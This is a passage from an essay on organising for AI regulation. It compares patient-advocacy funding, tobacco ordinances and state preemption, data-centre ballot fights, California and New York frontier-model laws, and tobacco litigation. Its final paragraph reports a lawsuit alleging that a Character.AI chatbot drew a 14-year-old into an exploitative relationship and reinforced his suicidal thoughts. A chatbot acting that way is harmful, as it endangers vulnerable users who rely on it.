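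Research funding was an easier demand than a safety rule, because hardly anyone loses money when the Army pays for cancer research. According to Swarthmore College's *Spending Strategy*, Best's 2019 book *Common Enemies* found that disease campaigns tend to choose narrow targets and avoid controversial goals, with HIV/AIDS as the exception. An AI group could start by asking for a public research program with seats for affected people, but winning one wouldn't show that the group could also win a limit on frontier models.

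### Who pays for patients' voices

Many patient-advocacy groups take money from companies that sell to patients. McCoy, Carniol and colleagues (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations*, used tax records, annual reports and websites to examine 104 American groups with revenues of at least $7.5 million a year.

| Finding | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported money from drug, device or biotechnology companies | 86 of 104 | 83% |
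| Had a current industry executive on the board | 37 of 104 | 36% |
| Published a policy on conflicts between the group and its donors | 12 of 104 | 12% |
| Received at least $1 million a year from industry | At least 23 of the 59 that published amounts | 39% |
| Said explicitly that it refuses industry money | 1 of 104 | 1% |

Of the 18 groups that did not report industry money, 13 published no information about their donors. If all 13 took industry money, the true share of groups taking it would be 95 percent.

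Smaller groups are somewhat less likely to take industry money. In a survey of 289 leaders, whose groups had a median revenue of nearly $300,000, 67 percent reported industry funding, according to MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding*. Only 8 percent felt pressure to conform to the interests of corporate donors. That is only partly reassuring, because a company has little need to press a group that already avoids discussing drug prices. eMarketer's *US pharma reputation slides among patient groups* cites a more recent federal report that put the share of funded groups at more than half. The samples differ too much to show whether the share has fallen.

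Industry funding of patient groups still matters in current policy disputes. Public Citizen (2026), writing about Medicare's drug price negotiations, argued that this funding makes groups more sympathetic to industry positions and readier to speak up when companies ask. It wanted the groups to disclose the funding whenever they join a policy debate, but didn't want them barred from taking part. The *Open Payments Expansion Act* (2025), a US Senate bill, would make drug and device companies publish their payments to patient groups. It would also cover payments through third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Expand Sunshine Act Reporting for Manufacturers*. With a similar rule for AI companies, the child-safety groups that OpenAI's coalition approached would not have had to read the small print to learn of the company's funding.

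### What people affected by AI have to work with

AIDS activists had a disease that doctors could diagnose and an agency that had to rule on each drug. People harmed by AI in the United States had only partial equivalents in late 2026.

| AIDS patients had | Nearest equivalent for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis | A saved chat log, a deepfake or a rejected job application | An agreed way to tell whether AI caused the harm |
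| Doctors who saw hundreds of cases | Therapists, teachers and lawyers who see a few | A profession that collects and compares cases |
| Trial results | The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports; California's confidential reports of critical incidents | Complete records, and a count of users to turn incidents into rates |
| Independent review of each drug | Outside tests that developers agree to; compulsory bias audits of some hiring software in New York City | Compulsory audits of frontier models |
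| An agency with a decision to make and a public file, or *docket*, on it | Public comment when an agency proposes a rule; FDA review of chatbots sold as medical devices | An agency that must approve a frontier model before release |
| Committee seats | Company advisory councils and occasional public hearings | A seat with a vote on whether to release a model |

The FDA, listed in this table, may be a useful place for families to gain experience. Its advisers held a public meeting in November 2025 on mental health devices that use generative AI, and anyone could submit comments. Patients have dealt with the agency for decades, but it may not have authority over a general-purpose chatbot that a lonely teenager uses as a therapist.

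Lack of leverage is a harder problem. Researchers needed AIDS patients to enroll in trials, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users doesn't need any particular family. Some groups do have leverage because developers need their cooperation. School districts can refuse to buy a chatbot, data workers can describe what they see in training material, and hospitals can demand test results before they install a product. A parents' group would be stronger in a technical meeting if a few large school districts had agreed to follow its purchasing advice.

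### How a group could become competent

1. *Choose one document.* It might be a developer's report on how its chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers. Members can learn what they need to understand that report, as ACT UP's members did with a single trial.
2. *Write a shared glossary.* New members should be able to follow a meeting within a few weeks.
3. *Find a critic inside the field.* Statisticians and former company testers may have been making the same complaints for years without an audience.
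4. *Collect cases in a standard form.* Each should record the product, date, user's age, relevant messages and outcome, with the family's consent and a plan for protecting the data.
5. *Publish a proposal before asking for a meeting.* It should name the test, who runs it and what happens after a failure. Bring five requests, even if the group has forty.
6. *Rotate the people who attend.* Each negotiator should train a successor and report back to members in plain language.

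Knowing a little statistics helps a lot in these meetings. Suppose a company says that its chatbot never gave dangerous advice in 300 test conversations. When n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Here that is 1 percent, so if 100,000 teenagers had similar conversations, up to about 1,000 of them could get dangerous advice. A volunteer can learn this rule in an afternoon and use it to ask the company why it ran only 300 tests.

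### How to tell that a seat is only advisory

An advisory seat can still be worth having if the people in charge have to respond to the advice. The committee that recommended ddI was advisory, but the FDA nearly always follows such recommendations. A group can usually find out within a year whether those in charge have to respond.

If members receive a plan only after the company has announced it, that is one sign that they are there to comment on the wording. The group should also find out which committee makes the decision, because an AI company could give parents a seat on a well-being council while another team decides when to release the model. AIDS activists held out for a seat on the executive committee for this reason.

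Confidentiality rules can make even a voting seat useless, because a representative who can't tell members about a failed safety test can't ask them to protest it. It is also a bad sign if the company chooses the representatives or can remove one who criticizes it in public.

Before accepting an advisory role, the group should ask for written replies to its recommendations and set a date to review them. If after a year nobody can name a test, release date or product feature that changed because of its advice, the group should consider resigning publicly. Activists did this in early 1993, when they quit Hoffmann-La Roche's community advisory board together over the drug company's delays in testing a new AIDS drug.

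## Choosing city, state or national government: tobacco ordinances and AI laws

A parents' group with a good proposal for testing chatbots could take it to a city council, a state legislature or Congress. Congress could protect the most children, but a group with few members and little money may have a better chance at the city or state level.

A city council of seven can pass an ordinance with four votes, and each member may have won office by a few hundred votes. Fifty residents at a hearing can worry such a council much more than fifty letters can worry a US senator. Free riding is also less tempting in a small place, because people can see that their absence would noticeably shrink the crowd.

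Residents also make good witnesses, because they can describe problems that council members can check for themselves, such as the smoke a waiter breathes all evening or the data center fans that keep a neighbor awake. An industry that faces hundreds of councils also has to find allies in each town. "We can't be everywhere at once," Walker Merryman of the Tobacco Institute admitted in 1991, according to Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights' *Recipe for a Smokefree Society*.

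Local government also has weaknesses. A town may depend on one large taxpayer, its part-time officials may know little about the technology, and a company that loses a vote can sue.

### How nonsmokers turned to cities

On March 1, 1976, a few people who wanted to eat out without breathing smoke met at a house in Berkeley, California. Their group, led by law book editor Peter Hanauer, began as a chapter of GASP and later became Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights. In 1977 Berkeley limited smoking in restaurants and other public places, becoming the first American community with a local clean indoor air law, according to the organization's *Founder, Fighter, Force for Clean Air*.

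The activists then tried to restrict smoking across the whole state. California lets citizens put a proposed law on the ballot by petition, but voters rejected the smoking measures in 1978 and again in 1980. The tobacco industry spent $6 million to defeat the first, Proposition 5. That same year, the industry's own Roper poll identified nonsmokers' rights as the greatest threat to its survival.

After these defeats, the activists went back to campaigning in cities. San Francisco restricted smoking at work, and voters kept the ordinance when the industry forced a referendum on it. In 1986 the group published a guidebook so that people in other towns would not have to start from nothing. American communities had enacted nearly 400 restrictions by 1988, according to *The Role of Public Policy Change in Tobacco Control*, a National Cancer Institute history by Hobart, Shopland and colleagues that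 runs to the late 1990s.

The $6 million the tobacco industry spent against Proposition 5 would have come to $15,000 per town if divided among 400 towns. The industry could afford more, but money was only part of the problem. People distrusted tobacco companies so much that openly joining a local fight usually backfired. The companies therefore worked through restaurant owners and front groups.

Most early ordinances only required nonsmoking areas. Stronger ones followed as the evidence on secondhand smoke improved, and by the end of 1998, 227 local ordinances banned smoking in restaurants completely. More than 110 communities had smoke-free ordinances before Vermont passed the first state law with smoke-free provisions in 1993. California's statewide workplace smoking law took effect in 1995 and began covering bars in 1998, 21 years after Berkeley passed its ordinance.

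Local laws also let people check the industry's predictions. Front groups surveyed restaurant owners in Beverly Hills, who thought a smoking ban had cost them 30 percent of their business. After the city had repealed the ban, sales tax records showed that restaurant sales had risen 2.4 percent while it was in force.

Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights concluded that campaigners should nearly always begin locally. Maryland is a counterexample. In 1995 its workplace safety board proposed a strict statewide rule, and the legislature passed a weaker one that exempted bars. The share of indoor workers with smoke-free workplaces still rose from 53 percent in 1993 to 84 percent in 1996. In California, which relied mostly on local ordinances, the share had risen from 35 percent in 1990 to 65 percent in 1993. Campaigners in a state with sympathetic officials may therefore not need to win local ordinances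 first.

### What the winning cities had in common

Local campaigns often fail too. *Evaluation of Community and Organizational Characteristics of Smoke-free Ordinance Campaigns* (Ahrens, Uebelher and Remington, 2005) compared 15 Wisconsin cities where campaigners sought smoke-free restaurants between 1992 and 2002. The campaigns succeeded in nine cities and failed in six.

| | Nine winners | Six losers |
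|---|---|---|
| Leaders with extensive political or civic experience | 8 | 2 |
| Heavy newspaper coverage throughout | 9 | 0 |
| Clear support from the local newspaper's editorials | 7 | 0 |
| Identified supporters, as a share of voters in the last election for governor | 13% | 9% |
| Average Democratic vote | 56% | 49% |
| Average county smoking rate | 25.7% | 23.3% |

Of the two winners without clear editorial support, River Falls had a newspaper that took no position, and Madison had two papers that disagreed.

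The cities that won tobacco ordinances had slightly more smokers than the cities that lost and were only slightly richer. Kenosha, a car-making city, passed its ordinance even though none of its 150 restaurants was smoke-free at the time.

Two of the first three campaigns failed, and in 1998 a statewide group, SmokeFree Wisconsin, changed its approach. The group, which the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation supported, hired a manager who had run political campaigns. Local organizers found supporters by telephoning voters and putting reply cards in newspapers, then asked those supporters to call their council members.

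The study can't show that experience or publicity caused the victories. The people who rated the campaigns already knew them well, and a newspaper may give more space to a campaign that looks likely to win. With so few cities, chance alone would produce a gap in leaders' experience at least this unusual about one time in eleven. Still, a campaign can hire an experienced organizer much more easily than it can change how a city votes. An AI group that can pay one person to work on a local campaign should probably hire someone who has won a council vote rather than another AI expert.

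### Is a weak law a good first step?

Most American smoking laws never changed in strength after they passed, according to *The pattern of indoor smoking restriction law transitions, 1970-2009* (Sanders-Jackson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2013). The researchers classified each law's strength, from no restriction to completely smoke-free, and followed any changes. Of 6,648 new local laws, 5,148 (77 percent) stayed at the same strength, as did 115 of 158 state laws (73 percent). Campaigners often accept a weak law in the hope of strengthening it later, but the researchers advised them to pass a strong law the first time.

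These figures probably make laws look more fixed than they are. Nearly half of the laws dated from the study's last decade, so many had only a few years to change. Laws that were completely smoke-free from the start could not become stronger. Even a weak law that never changes helps people if the alternative was no law.

The finding does count against accepting a weak bill in the hope of strengthening it later. If a campaign wants independent audits of AI models, it should try to get them into the first law, even if they start two years later. Dropping the audits makes sense when the bill would otherwise fail, but campaigners shouldn't promise their members that the legislature will soon restore the audit requirement.

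### How the tobacco industry answered

A single state law could override hundreds of local ones, so in the 1980s the tobacco industry began asking legislatures to preempt stricter city smoking rules. Those rules threatened cigarette sales. A Philip Morris study found that smokers who couldn't smoke at work smoked 11 to 15 percent less than average and quit at a rate 84 percent higher.

Preemption often came in a bill that appeared to protect public health. A 1991 Smokeless Tobacco Council memo described a meeting between Philip Morris executives and California legislators. The Assembly's Speaker thought the bill could win preemption only if it had the "appearance" of a comprehensive tobacco law. Health groups in several places supported such bills before they understood what they would lose.

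*The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) combined records of local laws in 2001 with a national survey of workplace rules and attitudes. By then, 3,292 municipalities had ordinances restricting smoking. The 18 states with preemption averaged 34.8 each, compared with 80.8 in the other states and Washington, DC. The difference was large but not statistically significant, because the numbers varied so much within each group. California had 706 ordinances and Massachusetts had 471. Without those two, the average for places without preemption drops to about 48.

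In the survey, fewer people in preempted states worked in smoke-free workplaces, but after adjustment for other differences the gap fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Smokers in those states were significantly less likely to support smoke-free rules. Mowery and colleagues suggest that local debates change minds and that preemption prevents those debates. Legislators may also have passed preemption in states where smokers already disliked restrictions, and a survey from one period can't separate the two explanations.

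Following states over time gives better evidence. In *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control*, Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues (2025) found that from 1999 to 2021, significantly fewer localities passed smoke-free workplace laws while preemption was in force. In Illinois, 2 localities passed such laws under preemption and 27 after its repeal. In Louisiana the numbers were 0 and 21. A state that repeals preemption may already be turning against smoking, so repeal may not explain the whole increase. Some cities also restricted smoking under preemption, for example in parks or at transit stops that the state law didn't mention.

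### Data centers on the ballot

The campaign against data centers is the AI campaign that most resembles the early nonsmokers' movement. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) estimated $64 billion in halted investment for the third quarter.

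Monterey Park, a California city of about 62,000 people, shows how a local campaign can grow. The Australian company HMC Capital wanted to build a 250,000-square-foot data center there. The city imposed a moratorium in late January. On March 4 the council voted unanimously to put a permanent ban on the June ballot, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. HMC Capital withdrew in April, The Real Deal (2026) reported. By the day after the June vote, 86 percent of the ballots counted favored the ban, according to Governing, and only another public vote can undo it.

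Other local governments chose temporary pauses. A Bipartisan Policy Center report in July counted 54 local moratoriums, according to S&P Global. Montgomery County, Maryland, for example, stopped issuing permits for large data centers for 18 months while it wrote longer-term rules. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that New York adopted the first statewide moratorium that month, but that other governors and legislatures hesitated to follow. By September, some governments were acting before any developer had applied, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

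*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that on November 3, voters sided with limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. They approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centers, including 5 full bans and 12 partial ones, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

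Citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the data center ballot measures, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group, supported charter amendments in ten of the state's cities and villages. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reported that all ten passed.

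These results are good evidence that people will organize over AI, but the dollar figures are a less reliable measure of the movement's power. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) examined an earlier Data Center Watch report and noted that permits or changes in regulation had caused many of the delays. In several large cases, the company proposing the data center had filed a similar plan nearby.

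Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argued in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* that opponents seem to do best against speculative, early-stage proposals that might never have gone ahead. Suppose 60 of every 100 such proposals would collapse anyway, and 75 collapse when neighbors object. The neighbors have then stopped 15 projects, but a tracker could credit them with all 75.

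Well-funded projects are harder to stop. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, voted against a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let construction begin.

Large projects sometimes fail. In July 2026, S&P Global reported that Quality Technology Services had given up a 2,100-acre plan near Manassas National Battlefield Park in Virginia, which it had pursued for years, after protests and legal challenges. A small town may need to find a lawyer or a shared defense fund before it gathers more signatures.

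Data center opponents will probably also face preemption. Tobacco companies and their allies often introduced preemption bills in a state soon after its first local ordinances, and Schneier and Sanders warned that the Trump administration was willing to override state objections or build data centers on federal land.

### Does stopping a building make a model safer?

Blocking a data center affects the safety of AI models only if it changes how much computing power developers have or how they use it.

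Suppose local campaigns block a tenth of the data center capacity planned for a year, and developers rebuild 80 percent of that elsewhere. The developers lose 2 percent of the planned total. If capacity is doubling every year, they reach any given level of capacity about 11 days late. A frontier developer could also protect its largest training runs by giving its customers slower service.

The effect would be larger if many states imposed moratoriums at once, because developers would run out of places with enough land and electricity. The extra months could help safety researchers. But developers might respond by building in other countries or by spending less time on tests to make up for the delay, and a building ban doesn't require anyone to test a model.

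Defenders of campaigns against data centers can argue that the campaigns help in other ways. They teach residents how to run a petition and question an official, and they may frighten legislators into passing other AI rules. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes data centers as a proxy for people's wider worries about AI. Schneier and Sanders suspect the campaigns could instead make such rules less likely, because AI companies can tolerate losing many sites and may prefer that fight to one over how people use their products.

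I think data center campaigns are useful to a safety group mainly for meeting people who might later support other rules. A group could help with a town's zoning hearing and then invite the local organizers to testify on a state bill. It should tell them plainly that the bill and the zoning campaign have different goals.

Local campaigns can influence models more directly through school districts, which can refuse a chatbot. A purchasing rule could spread from district to district the way Hanauer's guidebook spread.

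### State laws on frontier models

In 2025, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed SB 1047, introduced a milder bill, SB 53. Encode and two other advocacy groups sponsored it, and Anthropic endorsed it. After the veto, Governor Gavin Newsom had appointed a panel of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more about safety. The report gave SB 53 some of the technical credibility that SB 1047 had lacked. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

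In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. ParentsTogether and the Tech Oversight Project organized a letter in which more than 150 parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill unchanged. Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

| | What campaigners lost | What the law requires |
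|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | SB 1047's shutdown capability and compulsory audits; outside audits in an earlier draft of SB 53 | Published safety plans; reports of serious incidents within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm; fines of up to $10 million for a first violation | Published safety plans; reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |

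In the dispute over broad coalitions, the parents' letter gives some support to McCoy's premise that people who organize over children's safety will support rules on catastrophic risk, since some of them did. The strongest clause disappeared in the final bargaining, as Leicht would have predicted, but industry pressure probably explains this better than the coalition's breadth does.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). So a demand that failed in one state succeeded in another within a year. Smoking laws rarely grew stronger once passed, but campaigners could still win better ones elsewhere. AI campaigners seem to be in the same position.

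A strong state law can help people in other states more with AI than it did with tobacco. A smoking ban in Illinois didn't protect waiters in Indiana. But if Illinois law requires an AI developer to have an auditor examine its safety practices, the developer will probably use the same practices everywhere.

Campaigners also accepted some preemption in SB 53, which bars California's cities and counties from making new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. They lost little, since few city councils could judge such a risk, but a California group can't start with a city and then go to the state on this issue, as Hanauer did in Berkeley and Sacramento.

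### The fight over federal preemption

The AI industry has more to gain from preemption by Congress than from winning in any one state. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Child-safety groups and attorneys general from both parties objected, and in July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again later that year through the annual defense bill and failed.

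On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so this one also called for an act of Congress.

The order said that the proposed federal law should leave alone states' rules on child safety, most rules on data center infrastructure, and states' own purchases of AI. These exceptions covered the issues on which voters had organized most visibly, but not rules on frontier models. If parents and people living near data centers keep the laws they care about, they have less reason to defend the others. A coalition against preemption could then lose its largest groups even if their members still oppose preemption.

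Congress had not passed a general ban on state AI laws by early December 2026, although the White House had renewed its request for one in March. California's law was in force, and New York had begun registering large developers before its law took effect on January 1, 2027.

The industry was divided. Schneier and Sanders observed that political groups linked to OpenAI favored federal control without interference from state regulators, while those backed by Anthropic favored stricter rules. They regarded both positions as mostly marketing. Campaigners can use the division whether or not that is true, but they should expect each company to support the rules that suit it.

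### The case for one national rule

A frontier model is much the same product in Ohio as in California. If developers follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, campaigners can affect the whole country by winning a law in one state. A fair objection is that California's legislators are then in effect making rules for Ohioans, who can't vote them out.

Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and fifty state agencies would compete to hire them. The federal government can also use classified information that a state auditor would never see, for instance about biological weapons. And it has to negotiate with other countries, which is easier if its own rules are clear.

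Tobacco provides another argument for a national rule, which could have covered the people whom the state-by-state approach leaves out. *Stuck in Neutral* found that 24 states still had no comprehensive smoke-free law at the end of 2014, and that no state passed one from 2012 through 2014. Eleven states had not changed their smoking laws since before 2000. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights reports that about two-thirds of the population now has comprehensive protection, half a century after the meeting in Berkeley.

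All this supports a national minimum. Unless stricter state rules do more harm than good, it doesn't support preventing states from going further. Stricter rules might do more harm if they conflicted with each other or if states used up scarce expertise on duplicate audits. A federal law could deal with duplication by making one audit valid in every state.

Preemption would also be risky because AI is changing so fast. If federal AI laws change as rarely as smoking laws did, a standard written in 2027 could still govern the models of 2035. Campaigners who have to compromise could ask for three terms:

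- The federal rule must be at least as strong as the strongest state law it replaces.
- States must be able to enforce it if the federal agency doesn't.
- Preemption should expire after three years unless Congress renews it.

A developer that wants only consistency should find these terms tolerable. One that rejects all three probably wants weaker rules.

### Which government for which harm

Campaigners can usually start with the lowest level of government that has power over the cause of the harm. The judgments below apply to the United States.

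| Harm | Where to start | What that government can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and water use from a data center | City or county | Refuse a permit, limit size, set noise rules | Stop the developer from moving to the next county |
| Higher electricity bills | State utility regulator | Make data centers pay for new power lines | Control fuel prices |
| Unsafe chatbots in schools | School district | Refuse to buy products that fail a test | Protect children at home |
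| Chatbots that harm minors at home | State | Require tests, and let families sue | Easily reach a small foreign company |
| Biased hiring software | City or state | Require audits and notice to applicants | Cover employers outside its borders |
| Poor safety practices at a frontier developer | Large state | Require plans, audits and incident reports | Use classified information or resist a valid federal law |
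| Export of advanced AI chips; military AI | Nation | Control exports and set rules for its own forces | Bind other countries |
| A race between countries to build dangerous AI | Treaty | Set shared limits and inspections | Bind a country that refuses to join |

The local-first approach does not work as well for the lower rows of the table, because ordinary people have the most influence over city councils, which have the least power over frontier models. Groups worried about catastrophic risk therefore need to work in state capitals and Congress from the start, and use local campaigns to recruit members.

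France shows that a national government can act without waiting for its cities. It banned smoking in workplaces in February 2007 and in bars and restaurants in January 2008. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* surveyed about 1,500 smokers and 500 nonsmokers before and after the law. Before it, 94 to 97 percent had seen people smoking in bars. Afterward 4 percent had, and four years later the figure was 6 to 8 percent. Support for the law rose after it took effect, even among smokers. So public attitudes can follow a national law as well as precede it, at least when people can easily see whether others are obeying.

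Countries also made a treaty on smoking, the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. It gives each country five years after joining to protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces and public places, according to *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures*. Countries need one another's agreement far more on AI than they did on smoking. A smoke-free law protects French waiters whether or not Germany passes one, but a French limit on dangerous AI would protect people in France much less if a developer in another country built the same system.

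## Using the courts: from tobacco to chatbots

A court has to respond to a lawsuit even if only one parent files it, whereas a legislature can ignore a petition from a thousand parents. If the case survives the company's first attempts to get it dismissed, it usually reaches *discovery*, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Few parents' groups could get such documents and testimony from an AI company by asking.

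A lawsuit can cost more than a family owns, and a ruling that makes chatbots safer also protects families who never sued. Contingency fees, class actions and suits by attorneys general each get around this free-rider problem.

### Who pays for a lawsuit

Under a *contingency fee*, a lawyer charges nothing unless the client wins, then takes a share of the money, often a third. The lawyer is in effect investing in the case. Let p be the chance of winning, D the damages, f the lawyer's share and K the cost of the lawyer's time, experts and travel. The case is worth taking if

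p × f × D > K

Suppose a bereaved family has a 30 percent chance of winning $5 million. A lawyer who takes a third of any award has an expected fee of $500,000. If the case costs $400,000, the lawyer can expect to gain $100,000, and the family usually risks no money of its own. But if the company files enough motions to raise the cost to $1 million, the lawyer can expect to lose $500,000 and should turn the family away, even though their case is as good as before.

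No lawyer would sue over the hypothetical $20 that each parent had at stake in the chatbot rule. In a *class action*, a few people sue for everyone with the same complaint, and the result generally binds all who don't opt out. Ten million claims of $20 add up to $200 million. With a 20 percent chance of winning and a 25 percent fee, a lawyer could expect to earn $10 million on average from a case that costs $5 million. The case can proceed even if the other parents free ride, but they have little reason to supervise the lawyer, who may prefer a quick, cheap settlement to a risky trial. A judge therefore has to approve any settlement.

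A state attorney general can sue on behalf of the public without recruiting anyone. Taxpayers cover the cost, and they can't free ride because taxes are compulsory. Voters elect most attorneys general, and many later run for governor, so a popular case gives them a private reason to act as policy entrepreneurs, but they can lose interest when the case stops being popular.

### Forty years of losing to tobacco companies

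An American smoker first sued a cigarette company over lung cancer in 1954. Over the next forty years, smokers and their families brought about 800 claims. They won at trial only twice, appeals courts reversed both verdicts, and the companies paid no damages.

In the early cases, the tobacco companies argued that they couldn't have foreseen the danger. After warnings appeared on every pack in 1966, they argued that smokers had known the danger and accepted it. Jurors tended to agree. The companies also refused to settle and made each case as expensive as they could. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in an internal memo that the company had won by making its opponents spend all their money.

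Rose Cipollone's case shows how well this worked. She died of lung cancer in 1984, and four years later a New Jersey jury awarded her husband $400,000 but found her 80 percent responsible for her illness. An appeals court overturned the award. The Supreme Court allowed parts of the case to continue, but the family dropped it in 1992. Their lawyers had spent millions, and a one-third fee on the original award would have been about $133,000.

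In 1994 about 60 law firms tried to solve the cost problem with a national class action, *Castano*, to which each firm promised $100,000 a year. The class would have included everyone in the United States who had become dependent on nicotine, tens of millions of people. A federal judge approved the class, but an appeals court reversed that decision in May 1996. State laws differed, and smokers had started for different reasons and heard different things about the risks, so the court doubted that a single trial could resolve all their claims.

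### The states sue for their own costs

In May 1994, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued tobacco companies to recover what the state had spent on treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. The state was a better plaintiff than an individual smoker because the companies couldn't defend themselves by arguing that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. The state could also use statistics to estimate its total costs, without proving what had caused each patient's cancer. Private lawyers paid for much of the work in return for a share of any winnings.

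Most other states followed, and in June 1997 the companies agreed to a national deal worth $368.5 billion. It would have given the FDA authority over tobacco and protected the companies from class actions. Congress had to approve it, but senators raised the price and removed much of the legal protection. The companies then turned against the bill, which failed in 1998. Some health advocates had opposed the legal protection on principle, and smokers kept their right to sue, but Congress didn't give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009.

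Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately. Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, had spent years fighting for the industry's files and would not settle unless the public could read them. His case went to trial and settled in May 1998, shortly before the jury was due to deliberate.

*Fighting Tobacco Smoking* (Leung, Leung and colleagues, 2009) reports that the Minnesota judgment and the later national settlement opened collections totaling about 40 million pages. The files showed that companies had known about the health risks for years and had targeted young people as "replacement smokers" for customers who quit or died.

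Researchers were still using the documents more than a decade later. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the ... Institute of Medicine Report*, studied about 1,000 of them to learn how companies tried to shape a 2001 scientific report on supposedly less harmful cigarettes. Philip Morris hired lobbyists to find ways to gain access to the process, and lawyers vetted what its scientists told the committee. The documents couldn't show that this changed the report's conclusions. Outsiders would probably never have known about the effort without lawsuits.

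### What the 1998 settlement changed

In November 1998 the four largest cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states and Washington, DC. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* (Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues, 2014) puts its cost at $206 billion over 25 years, plus $40 billion for the four states that had settled earlier. The annual payments continue beyond the 25 years for as long as the companies sell cigarettes in the United States.

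Under the settlement, the companies stopped advertising on billboards and using cartoon characters, and they closed the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying group. They also paid for a foundation that ran advertisements against youth smoking. From 1997 to 2003, the share of American twelfth graders who had smoked in the past month fell from about 37 to 24 percent. Higher prices and state programs also contributed to the decline.

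In return, the states gave up their claims over past conduct and some future claims. Individual smokers could still sue, but they got nothing from the settlement. The $246 billion comes to about $9.8 billion a year, or 43 cents on each of the roughly 23 billion packs that Americans then bought annually. The largest companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately, so smokers paid most of the cost. States also passed laws that made companies outside the agreement set aside similar amounts, which stopped new competitors from undercutting the companies that had signed.

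Critics called the agreement a tax that no legislature had voted for. They had a point, because attorneys general and private lawyers had set national policy in closed negotiations. Arbitrators awarded the lawyers for Mississippi, Florida and Texas about $8 billion, payable over many years. On the other hand, Congress had just had the chance to act and failed to do so.

The agreement didn't require states to spend the money on preventing smoking. Michigan put 75 percent of its share into a scholarship program, and North Carolina gave more than half of its initial money to tobacco growers and affected communities. According to a count cited by Jayawardhana and colleagues, only five states spent as much on youth programs as federal health officials recommended.

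Jayawardhana and colleagues also compared payments with the strength of each state's tobacco control from 1999 to 2006, and found that higher payments were associated with weaker control. The estimate looks too large to take literally, since it implies that an extra $3 per resident would lower a state's tobacco control score by about one standard deviation. Still, the payments depended on cigarette sales, which gave state treasurers a reason to want people to keep smoking.

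A campaign that wants AI companies to pay for safety research should therefore get that purpose written into the settlement. Having the companies pay a fixed sum into an independent fund would be better than giving the government a share of chatbot sales.

### Quebec's smokers win, then wait

Two groups of Quebec smokers sued three tobacco companies by class action in 1998 and won at trial in 2015. In March 2019 an appeals court upheld CAD 13.5 billion in damages, according to Eisenhauer, Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Perspective on Cancer Control*. Quebec's legislature had helped the smokers in 2009 by letting claimants prove causation with statistics alone. To qualify for cancer or emphysema damages, a smoker needed to have smoked at least 87,600 cigarettes, the equivalent of a pack a day for 12 years.

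The companies immediately obtained protection from their creditors, which froze the award and other suits, including claims by all ten provinces for more than CAD 500 billion in health costs. A court approved a CAD 32.5 billion plan in March 2025, and it took effect that August, 27 years after the smokers sued. About CAD 24 billion was for provinces and territories, less than 5 percent of what the provinces had sought. Quebec victims or their heirs could get up to CAD 100,000 each, but many victims had died while waiting.

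Eisenhauer and colleagues had called the negotiations a one-time opportunity to reform the industry. Health charities complained that the final plan did almost nothing to reduce smoking.

### Chatbot lawsuits in late 2026

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

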